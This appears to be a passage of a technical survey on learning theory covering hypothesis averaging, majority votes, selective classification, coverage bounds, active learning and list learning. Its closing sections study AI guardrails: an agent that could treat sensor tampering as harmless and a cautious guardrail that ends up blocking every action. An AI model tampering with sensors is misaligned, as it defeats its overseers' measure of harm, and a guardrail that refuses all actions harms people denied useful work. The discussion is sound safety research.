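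One method gives each hypothesis a weight proportional to exp(−L/8), where L is its total loss so far. A Gibbs learner uses the same weights, but this method averages the hypotheses' predictions instead of drawing one hypothesis. It computes a weighted average before seeing each of the n examples, then takes the mean of these n averages.

If labels and predictions lie between −1 and 1, a short argument bounds the excess risk for N hypotheses. The function exp(−(y − c)²/8) is concave in the prediction c, so its value at a weighted average is at least the weighted average of its values. Let W be the mean of exp(−L/8) over all N hypotheses. It starts at 1. Each new example multiplies W by a factor no larger than exp(−ℓ/8), where ℓ is the current average's loss on that example. If T is the total loss of the successive averages, the final W is therefore at most exp(−T/8). It is also at least 1/N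 times the best hypothesis's own exp(−L/8), because that hypothesis is one of the N. Taking logarithms gives

T ≤ L(h*) + 8·ln N

Each average is evaluated on an example that did not influence its weights, so its expected loss on that example is its risk. Dividing by n shows that the final prediction rule has expected excess risk at most 8·ln(N)/n.

No method that selects a single hypothesis can match this rate. Suppose that in the two-constant problem the probability of +1 approaches 1/2 as the sample grows, so that the two constants remain hard to tell apart. A minimiser that breaks ties at random then picks the wrong constant about 16% of the time at every sample size. Any other selection rule makes this mistake at least as often, either on this source or on the same source with the labels reversed.

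| Examples | Probability of +1 | Average excess risk of the minimiser | Limit for averaging on any source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.063 | 0.055 |
| 10,000 | 0.505 | 0.0063 | 0.00055 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5005 | 0.00063 | 0.0000055 |

With N hypotheses and n examples, the worst-case excess risk is of order √(ln(N)/n) for the best selection method and ln(N)/n for the best averaging method. For 1,000 hypotheses and 10,000 examples, these are 0.026 and 0.0007, ignoring constants.

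This advantage exists because the class has a gap between its members. If the class contained every constant from −1 to 1, the minimiser would predict the sample mean. With 100 examples from the original source, its average excess risk would be only 0.0099, without averaging any hypotheses. The advantage also does not extend to counting errors, because a vote between "always +1" and "always −1" has to choose one of them, just as the minimiser does.

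### When a vote is worse than its voters

For yes/no answers, a vote can do worse than its average member. Let q be the share of voters that err on a case. The majority errs only if q is at least 1/2, and then 2q is at least 1. The vote's loss is therefore at most 2q on every case, and averaging over cases gives

risk of the vote ≤ 2 · average risk of the voters

What happens within this limit depends on where the errors fall. Suppose three voters each err on 20% of cases.

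| Pattern of errors | Error rate of the vote |
|---|---|
| No two voters err on the same case | 0% |
| Errors are independent | 10.4% |
| All three err on the same cases | 20% |
| Exactly two voters share every error | 30% |

If exactly 51 of 101 voters are wrong whenever any of them is wrong, the vote's error rate is 1.98 times the average voter's. In the earlier loan example, a vote among the three rules makes two errors, as many as each rule makes alone.

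Training voters on separate data makes shared errors less likely but leaves each voter with fewer examples. For example, suppose the hypotheses are threshold rules, the labels have no noise, the readings are uniformly distributed, and the minimiser places its threshold at the lowest reading labelled 1. Its average risk is about 1/n when trained on the full sample and about 3/n when trained on a third of it. A vote of three thresholds, each trained on a separate third, is equivalent to using the middle one, which has an average risk of about 2.5/n. This is lower than the average risk of a single voter but two and a half times that of one minimiser trained on the full sample. Bagging avoids this loss because about 63% of full-size draws contain the lowest reading labelled 1, so the majority vote puts the threshold in the same place as the full-sample minimiser.

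Votes also take more computation. *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* (Høgsgaard, 2025) notes that Hanneke's vote and bagging both train each voter on a fixed share of the sample, so they become slow if training time grows quickly with the amount of data. The paper constructs an optimal vote that gives the minimiser only 550d examples at a time, or 5,500 for d = 10, although the algorithm also has to evaluate the resulting hypotheses on the rest of the data. However, if training time grows with the square of the sample size, training three voters on separate thirds of the data takes a third as long as training one minimiser on all of it. Every prediction then requires three evaluations instead of one.

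A majority vote is also harder to inspect than a single hypothesis. A vote of three decision trees with eight leaves each can combine those leaves in up to 512 ways, and a reader can't explain the majority's answer from any one tree. If the hypothesis class was chosen for its readability, a vote that falls outside the class loses that advantage.

The theorems about voters in this section apply to hypotheses trained on particular subsamples. They don't cover a vote over an arbitrary near-optimal set, whose members are all selected using the same sample. For such a vote, the factor of two gives a weaker guarantee. Each member's risk is at most R* + ε + 2Δ, so the vote's risk is at most twice that. With R* = 0.1, ε = 0.046 and Δ = 0.023, the bound is 0.192 for each member and 0.384 for the vote.

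The class with 2,010 inputs shows that voting over the whole set can do harm. After 12,000 examples, about five ordinary inputs are still missing from the sample, along with the ten that never occur. Every hypothesis that fits the sample labels ten of these 15 inputs 1, so two thirds of the hypotheses label each missing input 1. An equal vote therefore labels all 15 of them 1. It is wrong on the five ordinary ones and has a risk of 0.0025, while the average member has a risk of 0.0017. With only 10,000 examples, about 23 inputs are missing, and fewer than half of the hypotheses label each one 1. The vote then labels everything 0 and makes no errors, so in this case the additional 2,000 examples make the vote worse.

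## What is lost when the learner answers only where the hypotheses agree?

In the example with 2,010 inputs, a learner that answers only when all the rules that fit the sample agree would have avoided the vote's errors after 12,000 examples. It would have abstained on the five ordinary inputs missing from the sample, or 0.25% of cases. After 10,000 examples, it would have abstained on about 0.65% of cases, all of which the vote got right.

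### What agreement guarantees

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied this rule in the realisable case, where the set is the version space. The proof that it never errs takes two lines:

- The true rule makes no errors on the sample, so it is in the version space.
- If all members give a new input the same answer, that is also the true rule's answer, so it is correct.

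The argument doesn't use probability, so it holds for small and unrepresentative samples too. The new input can also come from a different source, as long as the same rule determines its label.

El-Yaniv and Wiener also proved that no learner with this guarantee can answer more often. Suppose a learner answers 1 for an input on which two consistent hypotheses disagree. The hypothesis that predicts 0 also fits the sample and could be the true rule, so the learner may be wrong.

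When no hypothesis in the class is perfect, the guarantee is weaker. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2015), in *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification*, use a tolerance of 2Δ, which keeps the best hypothesis in the set with high probability. Every unanimous answer then matches the best hypothesis's answer, even when that answer is wrong.

For the ten patients, this tolerance keeps every threshold above 0.05 and at most 0.75, so the learner answers only for readings of at most 0.05 or at least 0.75, which is 30% of patients. It still errs on 10% of those patients, because the test flips labels at the same rate for every reading. Abstaining can also raise the error rate. If the best hypothesis errs on 10% of all cases and all those errors fall among the 30% that the learner answers, a third of the learner's answers are wrong.

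Abstaining where the hypotheses disagree reduces the error rate when errors tend to occur there. McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT models were all correct on 66% of the questions in the standard test and all wrong on 5%. A system that answered only when all 100 agreed would have answered at most 71% of the questions, with an error rate of at most about 7%. A single model answers every question and has an error rate of about 16%.

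### The price in coverage

The learner loses coverage, which is the share of cases it answers, or one minus the probability of the disagreement region. For thresholds without label noise, this region is the gap between the highest reading labelled 0 and the lowest reading labelled 1. If n readings are drawn uniformly from an interval, they divide it into n + 1 gaps, which average 1/(n + 1) of its length. The gap containing the true threshold is about twice as long on average, because the threshold is more likely to fall in a long gap. The learner therefore leaves an average of about 2/(n + 1) of cases unanswered, which is 2% after 99 patients and 0.2% after 999.

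A minimiser that puts its threshold in the middle of the gap misclassifies about 1/(2n) of patients, so the abstaining learner abstains on about four patients for each error it avoids.

The price can be much higher. For a finite class of N hypotheses, El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that with probability at least 1 − δ the disagreement region has a probability of at most

(N·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

The proof takes a union bound over groups of hypotheses. If the members of a group disagree on more than a share κ of cases, the probability that none of the n examples falls among those cases is at most (1 − κ)ⁿ. An example among them would eliminate at least one member of the group. N hypotheses form 2ᴺ groups, so the union bound adds a term of N·ln 2, whereas the bound for a single minimiser contains only ln N.

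With 1,000 hypotheses, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the learner may have to leave up to 7% of cases unanswered. Under the same conditions, any minimiser has a risk of at most 0.1%. With a million hypotheses, the bound on the minimiser's risk rises to 0.17%, but the coverage bound no longer guarantees that the learner will answer any cases.

A learner can also answer some of the disputed cases, using any consistent hypothesis. El-Yaniv and Wiener's bound on the resulting error rate rises almost in proportion to the share of disputed cases answered. For 1,000 hypotheses, the bound rises from zero at 93% coverage to about 0.1% at full coverage.

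### A class with a rule for every point

Suppose the class contains the all-zero rule and, for every point, a rule that is 1 at that point and 0 elsewhere. The data come from a continuous distribution, and the true rule is all-zero. After n examples, all labelled 0, the version space contains the all-zero rule and every single-point rule whose point is not in the sample. Each of these rules has zero risk because a single point has probability zero. A learner that picks any minimiser is therefore right about practically every new case.

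The abstaining learner never answers on a new input, however many examples it has seen. For any new input x, the all-zero rule predicts 0 and the rule for x predicts 1, so the hypotheses in the set agree only on the n inputs already seen. This class has VC dimension 1, the same as thresholds, so VC dimension cannot determine coverage.

Ordinary classes can have the same problem. El-Yaniv and Wiener place inputs on two arcs that bulge towards each other, with a straight line between them separating the labels. A new point on either arc lies beyond the straight segments joining the sample points on that arc, so some line separates it from them while still classifying the whole sample correctly. Coverage is therefore zero for every sample size, even though every minimiser's risk tends to zero.

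These cases differ in how many examples it takes to determine the version space. For thresholds, the two readings on either side of the gap are enough. *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (2014) gives an example in which unions of k intervals need at most 4k. For the single-point class and the arcs, every example is needed.

El-Yaniv and Wiener bound coverage in terms of this number, which a learner can calculate from its sample. If the inputs to a linear classifier come from a mixture of Gaussians, the number grows only as a power of ln n, and coverage approaches 100% as n grows.

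The learner can check for agreement without listing the version space. For linear classifiers, it can add the new input to the sample with one label, then with the other, and abstain if a line can separate the classes both times. Wiener and El-Yaniv extend this test to noisy data by comparing the empirical risks of the best hypothesis that predicts each label for the new input. For a patient with a reading of 0.7, the best threshold that predicts 1 makes one error on the ten patients, and the best that predicts 0 makes three. The difference in empirical risk is 0.2, so the learner answers 1 if its tolerance is below 0.2 and abstains otherwise. On medical data, an approximate version of this test consistently did better than abstaining near the decision boundary.

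### The disagreement coefficient

The disagreement coefficient measures how quickly the disagreement region shrinks as hypotheses approach the best one. Let B(r) be the set of hypotheses that differ from the best hypothesis h* on at most a share r of cases. The coefficient is

θ(r₀) = the largest value, over all r > r₀, of P(disagreement region of B(r)) / r

| Class and source | Members of B(r) | Their disagreement region | Coefficient as r₀ approaches 0 |
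|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds, uniform inputs | Thresholds within r of the best | 2r | 2 |
| All-zero and single-point rules, N equally common inputs | All rules, once r reaches 1/N | All inputs | N |
| All-zero and single-point rules, continuous inputs | All rules, for every r | All inputs | Infinite |

In the last two rows, the best hypothesis is the all-zero rule. Each single-point rule is almost identical to it, but for every input, some single-point rule disagrees with the all-zero rule.

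Wiener and El-Yaniv use the disagreement coefficient θ to bound the disagreement region in the agnostic case. With a tolerance of 2Δ, every hypothesis in the set has excess risk at most 4Δ. If hypotheses with small excess risk also rarely differ from h*, the whole set lies inside some B(r), and its disagreement region has probability at most θ·r.

In the threshold example, the excess risk is 0.8 times the distance from the best threshold. With 1,000 possible thresholds and 10,000 patients, 4Δ is 0.092, so r is 0.092/0.8 = 0.115 and the learner abstains on at most 23% of patients. This limit shrinks like 1/√n, whereas the region where the hypotheses disagree shrinks like 1/n when labels have no noise.

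The condition linking excess risk to distance can fail. On Marx and colleagues' square, every point gets different labels from at least two of the four equally good classifiers, so the learner would never answer, even with unlimited data.

A small disagreement coefficient is necessary for good coverage as well as sufficient. *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (2017) shows that if a learner matches the best hypothesis wherever it answers, and its abstention rate falls like 1/n up to logarithmic factors, then the coefficient can grow only logarithmically as r₀ shrinks.

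### When an adversary chooses some inputs

The coverage bounds assume that new inputs come from the same source as the sample. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) relaxes this assumption. In its model, T inputs arrive one at a time. Some are clean, meaning fresh draws from a fixed source, and an adversary chooses the others. The learner cannot tell which are which, but the true rule labels all of them. Every mistake counts against the learner, whereas an abstention counts only if the input was clean.

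The learner still makes no mistakes here if it answers only where the hypotheses agree. Whether it also answers most clean inputs, whatever the source, depends on the star number of the class. This is the size of the largest set of points for which some hypothesis in the class has, for each point, another hypothesis in the class that disagrees with it there and agrees with it on the rest of the set. Thresholds have a star number of 2, and the learner abstains on about 18 of 10,000 clean inputs. The single-point class has an infinite star number.

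To answer more often in such classes, a learner has to risk some mistakes. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, first consider a learner that knows the clean source. Let ρₖ be the probability that the current version space can label k fresh clean inputs in every possible way, so that ρ₁ is the probability of the disagreement region. For a chosen number β, the learner keeps track of

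1 + β·ρ₁ + β²·ρ₂ + … + βᵈ·ρ_d

For each new input, the learner calculates what this total would become under each label. If both results are large, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label with the larger result, so a mistake leaves at most three quarters of the total. The total starts no higher than (1 + β)ᵈ and never falls below 1, so the learner makes at most d·ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3) mistakes. The expected number of abstentions on clean inputs is at most 2T/β. With d = 1 and T = β = 10,000, these limits are 32 mistakes and 2 expected abstentions.

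This learner answers every input in the single-point example. It predicts 0 because the label 0 would leave the total at 1 + β, while the label 1 would leave a single rule and a total of 1. If the true rule labels some point 1, the learner makes one mistake, when that point appears, and only the true rule is left.

Without knowledge of the source, the cost is much higher. If the adversary fixes its inputs in advance, Blanchard and colleagues' learner makes on the order of T^α mistakes and d·T^(1−α) clean abstentions, where the user chooses α from 0 up to but not including 1. They also prove that no learner can improve on this trade-off for every class of VC dimension d. For d = 1 and T = 10,000, ignoring constants, the options include:

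| α | Mistakes | Clean abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1/2 | 100 | 100 |
| 3/4 | 1,000 | 10 |

The first guarantee for every class with finite VC dimension appeared only in February 2026, in Yu and Blanchard's *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*. It limits each kind of error to about T^(3/4), or 1,000 in this example.

Edelman and Goel (2026) explain in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* why about √T errors are unavoidable even for some classes with d = 1. Their inputs are the nodes of a tree, and each hypothesis assigns 1 to the nodes on one path from the root and 0 to all others. For T = 10,000, the inputs come in about 100 blocks of 100. Each block draws from about 100 children of one node on the true path, and only one of those children continues the path. One block is clean and the adversary supplies the others, but all the blocks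 look alike.

An abstention then has about a 1 in 100 chance of falling in the clean block. Predicting 0 has the same chance, up to a constant factor, of hitting the child on the path. Either choice leads to about 0.01 errors per round on average, for a total on the order of 100. A learner that knew the source would recognise the clean block.

Adversaries that react to the learner's answers are harder to handle. Blanchard and colleagues prove a similar trade-off against them only for classes with additional structure, such as linear classifiers. In all these results the adversary cannot falsify labels.

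### Asking for a label

Instead of abstaining, a learner can ask someone for the answer. In active learning, inputs are plentiful but labels are expensive, so the learner chooses which labels to request. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) relates the abstention rule to an active learner called CAL, which requests a label only when hypotheses in the version space disagree about an input, because the label is already known when they agree.

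For thresholds, the kth input falls in the disagreement region with probability about 2/k. With the true threshold at 0.4, the learner requests about 14 labels for 1,000 inputs and about 27 for a million. It ends with exactly the same version space as if it had seen every label. In the single-point example, it requests every label.

According to *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025), CAL achieves exponential label savings if and only if the abstention rule achieves fast coverage.

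In *REALITrees*, Nguyen and colleagues apply the idea to noisy data. Their algorithm lists all near-optimal decision trees and gives each a weight that falls exponentially with its score, as in a Gibbs learner. It then requests the label of the input on which the weighted vote is most evenly split, recomputes the set and repeats. A traditional committee, by contrast, consists of trees trained on random subsets of the data or features, so some of its disagreement comes from poor trees.

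The comparison used 20 datasets and started from 20 labels each time. To reach 70%, 80% or 90% of the total improvement in accuracy, the new algorithm needed a median of less than half as many labels as random sampling, while the traditional committees sometimes needed more than twice as many. On some datasets, the new algorithm's accuracy was up to 0.045 higher than the committees'.

On synthetic data with 25% of labels flipped, the algorithm reached its final accuracy nearly 100 label requests before the traditional committees, but with 45% flipped it had no advantage. When the labels came from a linear rule that shallow trees cannot represent, every tree committee did worse than random sampling, although the algorithm's committee did less badly than the others. A poor hypothesis class is especially risky for active learning because its members may agree on a wrong answer, and without disagreement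 the learner has no basis for requesting the label.

A learner can also waste many label requests where noise makes outcomes close to a coin toss, because labels there do little to settle a disagreement. *Interactive Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2023) lets the final classifier abstain on such inputs for a fixed penalty, which exponentially reduces the number of labels needed without the usual assumption that noise is low. Here the classifier abstains because the outcome itself is uncertain, not because the hypotheses disagree, so abstaining might still be better even if the learner knew the best hypothesis.

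### Returning a list of answers

With more than two labels, a learner can narrow the possibilities without choosing one. A doctor, for example, may find a list of three likely diagnoses useful. The learner can list every label that some member of the near-optimal set predicts. This list includes the best hypothesis's answer whenever the set includes that hypothesis, but it may be very long. List learning instead fixes the maximum length k in advance and counts an error when the correct label is missing from the list.

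In *A Characterization of List Learnability*, Charikar and Pabbaraju (2022) proved that a learner that outputs lists of k labels can learn a class if and only if the class's k-DS dimension is finite. (DS stands for Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz, who introduced the version for k = 1.) This dimension is the largest number of points for which the class contains a finite collection of labellings where, for every labelling and every point, at least k others in the collection differ from it only at that point. Someone who knows the labels of all the other points then faces at least k + 1 possibilities for the remaining label, so a list of k must leave at least one out.

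In one of their examples, the inputs are the positive whole numbers. The first three can each have any of three labels, and every later input can have either of two, in all combinations. A learner that gives one label per input can only guess the labels of inputs it hasn't seen, and no sample size is enough for every source. A learner that gives two labels per input can list both possible labels for every later input, so it only has to learn about the first three. The 1-DS dimension is infinite, and the 2-DS dimension is 3.

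Pabbaraju (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning*, settled how many examples are necessary when a perfect rule exists. For a risk of α, the number is of order

(D + ln(1/δ)) / α

where D is the k-DS dimension. Earlier guarantees had D^1.5 in place of D, so for D = 100 they required about ten times as many examples, even without their logarithmic factors.

For single answers, the theorem has a practical constant of 9.64. With two labels, D is the VC dimension. With D = 10, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the risk is at most 0.015, compared with 0.026 in the classic bound for a minimiser. This learner takes a majority vote among predictors designed for the leave-one-out task, not among minimisers. Its guarantee is therefore useful at ordinary sample sizes, unlike those for votes among minimisers.

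### Acting on the worst case

Sometimes the learner has to act even though the hypotheses disagree. A cautious rule is to find the worst outcome that any hypothesis in the set predicts for each action, and choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. If the true hypothesis is in the set, the actual outcome will be no worse than the worst one predicted for that action.

Suppose a missed illness has a loss of 10 and an unnecessary treatment a loss of 1, and the clinic uses the ten-patient set for ε = 0.1. For a reading of 0.18, only 6% of the thresholds predict illness. If the clinic weights the thresholds equally, the expected loss is 0.94 with treatment and 0.6 without, so it would not treat. The worst-case loss is 1 with treatment and 10 without, so the clinic would treat under the cautious rule. Under that rule it treats everybody with a reading above 0.15, or 85% of patients, although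 illness begins at 0.4.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar rule as a guardrail for AI systems. Before the system acts, the guardrail estimates the probability of harm under each of several theories of how the world works. It blocks the action if that probability is above a set limit under any plausible theory. A theory's plausibility is its posterior probability, which combines its prior probability with how well it predicted the observations so far.

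If the observations are independent draws from one source, the guardrail can use the theory with the highest product of plausibility and predicted probability of harm. After enough data, the true theory is more plausible than any other, so any theory with a higher product than the true one must predict a higher probability of harm. The chosen theory's prediction is therefore an upper limit on the true probability. The theorem does not establish how much data is enough.

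An acting system changes what it observes, so Bengio and colleagues also prove a version without independent draws. They rank the theories by plausibility and keep each one that has at least a share α of the combined plausibility of itself and all theories ranked above it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's plausibility never falls below δ times its prior probability. It therefore always stays in the set if

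α < δ · (prior probability of the true theory)

The highest probability of harm that any theory in the set predicts is then a valid upper limit at every step. With equal priors and n observations, every theory in the set has an average log loss within ln(1/α)/n of the minimum, so it is also near-optimal.

Keeping several theories helps when the data cannot distinguish between them. One theory might define harm as actual damage, and another as whatever a sensor records as damage. Both fit the data equally well until somebody tampers with the sensor. A system that kept only the second theory could classify tampering as harmless. If the system keeps both, and tampering is harmful under the first, the worst-case rule blocks it.

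The guarantee requires the true theory to be among the candidates with a prior probability above zero. Someone also has to define harm and calculate the posterior probabilities, which is difficult for realistic theories. Nobody knows the prior probability of the true theory, so nobody can be sure that α is small enough.

The main objection is that a large enough set of theories can lead the guardrail to block every action. Suppose a prior gives probability 1/2 to the theory that all actions are safe, and divides the rest equally among a million theories that each predict harm from one particular action. Observing other actions does not distinguish between these theories. With α = 0.00001, the guardrail keeps only the first theory and allows everything. If one action is in fact harmful, α has to be below 0.000000025 to guarantee protection with δ = 0.05. The guardrail then keeps all the theories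 and blocks every untried action. This is the same problem as in the single-point example, with harm in place of the label 1.

Bengio and colleagues saw the same effect in a simulation with ten actions and 1,024 possible theories of their rewards. An unusually high reward caused an explosion that ended the episode. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. When α was close to 0, it rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. The theorem requires α to be at this cautious end, below about 0.00005 for δ = 0.05. Intermediate values gave results similar to averaging the theories' predictions, but without a useful guarantee. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as the first open problem for their proposal.

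Blocking an action is not always safe. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a guardrail that compares the predicted harm of answering with that of abstaining. Where abstaining carries risk, the threshold needs separate analysis, and a system that acts needs a conservative default. If the learner withholds a prediction, for example, the clinic must still treat the patient or send them home.

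Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, use a trusted mentor as the default. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but their agent also believes an action could bring a very large loss. Once it has received high rewards for some time, it has much to lose from untested schemes and avoids them. Whenever the value it expects falls below a fixed threshold, the mentor takes over, so the agent's caution doesn't lead to inaction.

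They prove that the agent's average reward approaches that of its best mentor, while it hands over control for exploration less and less often. They also prove that the agent's own policy never causes an event before a mentor has done so, provided that the event has a sufficiently simple description and a program can check whether it has occurred. The theorem does not protect against harm that a mentor has already caused.
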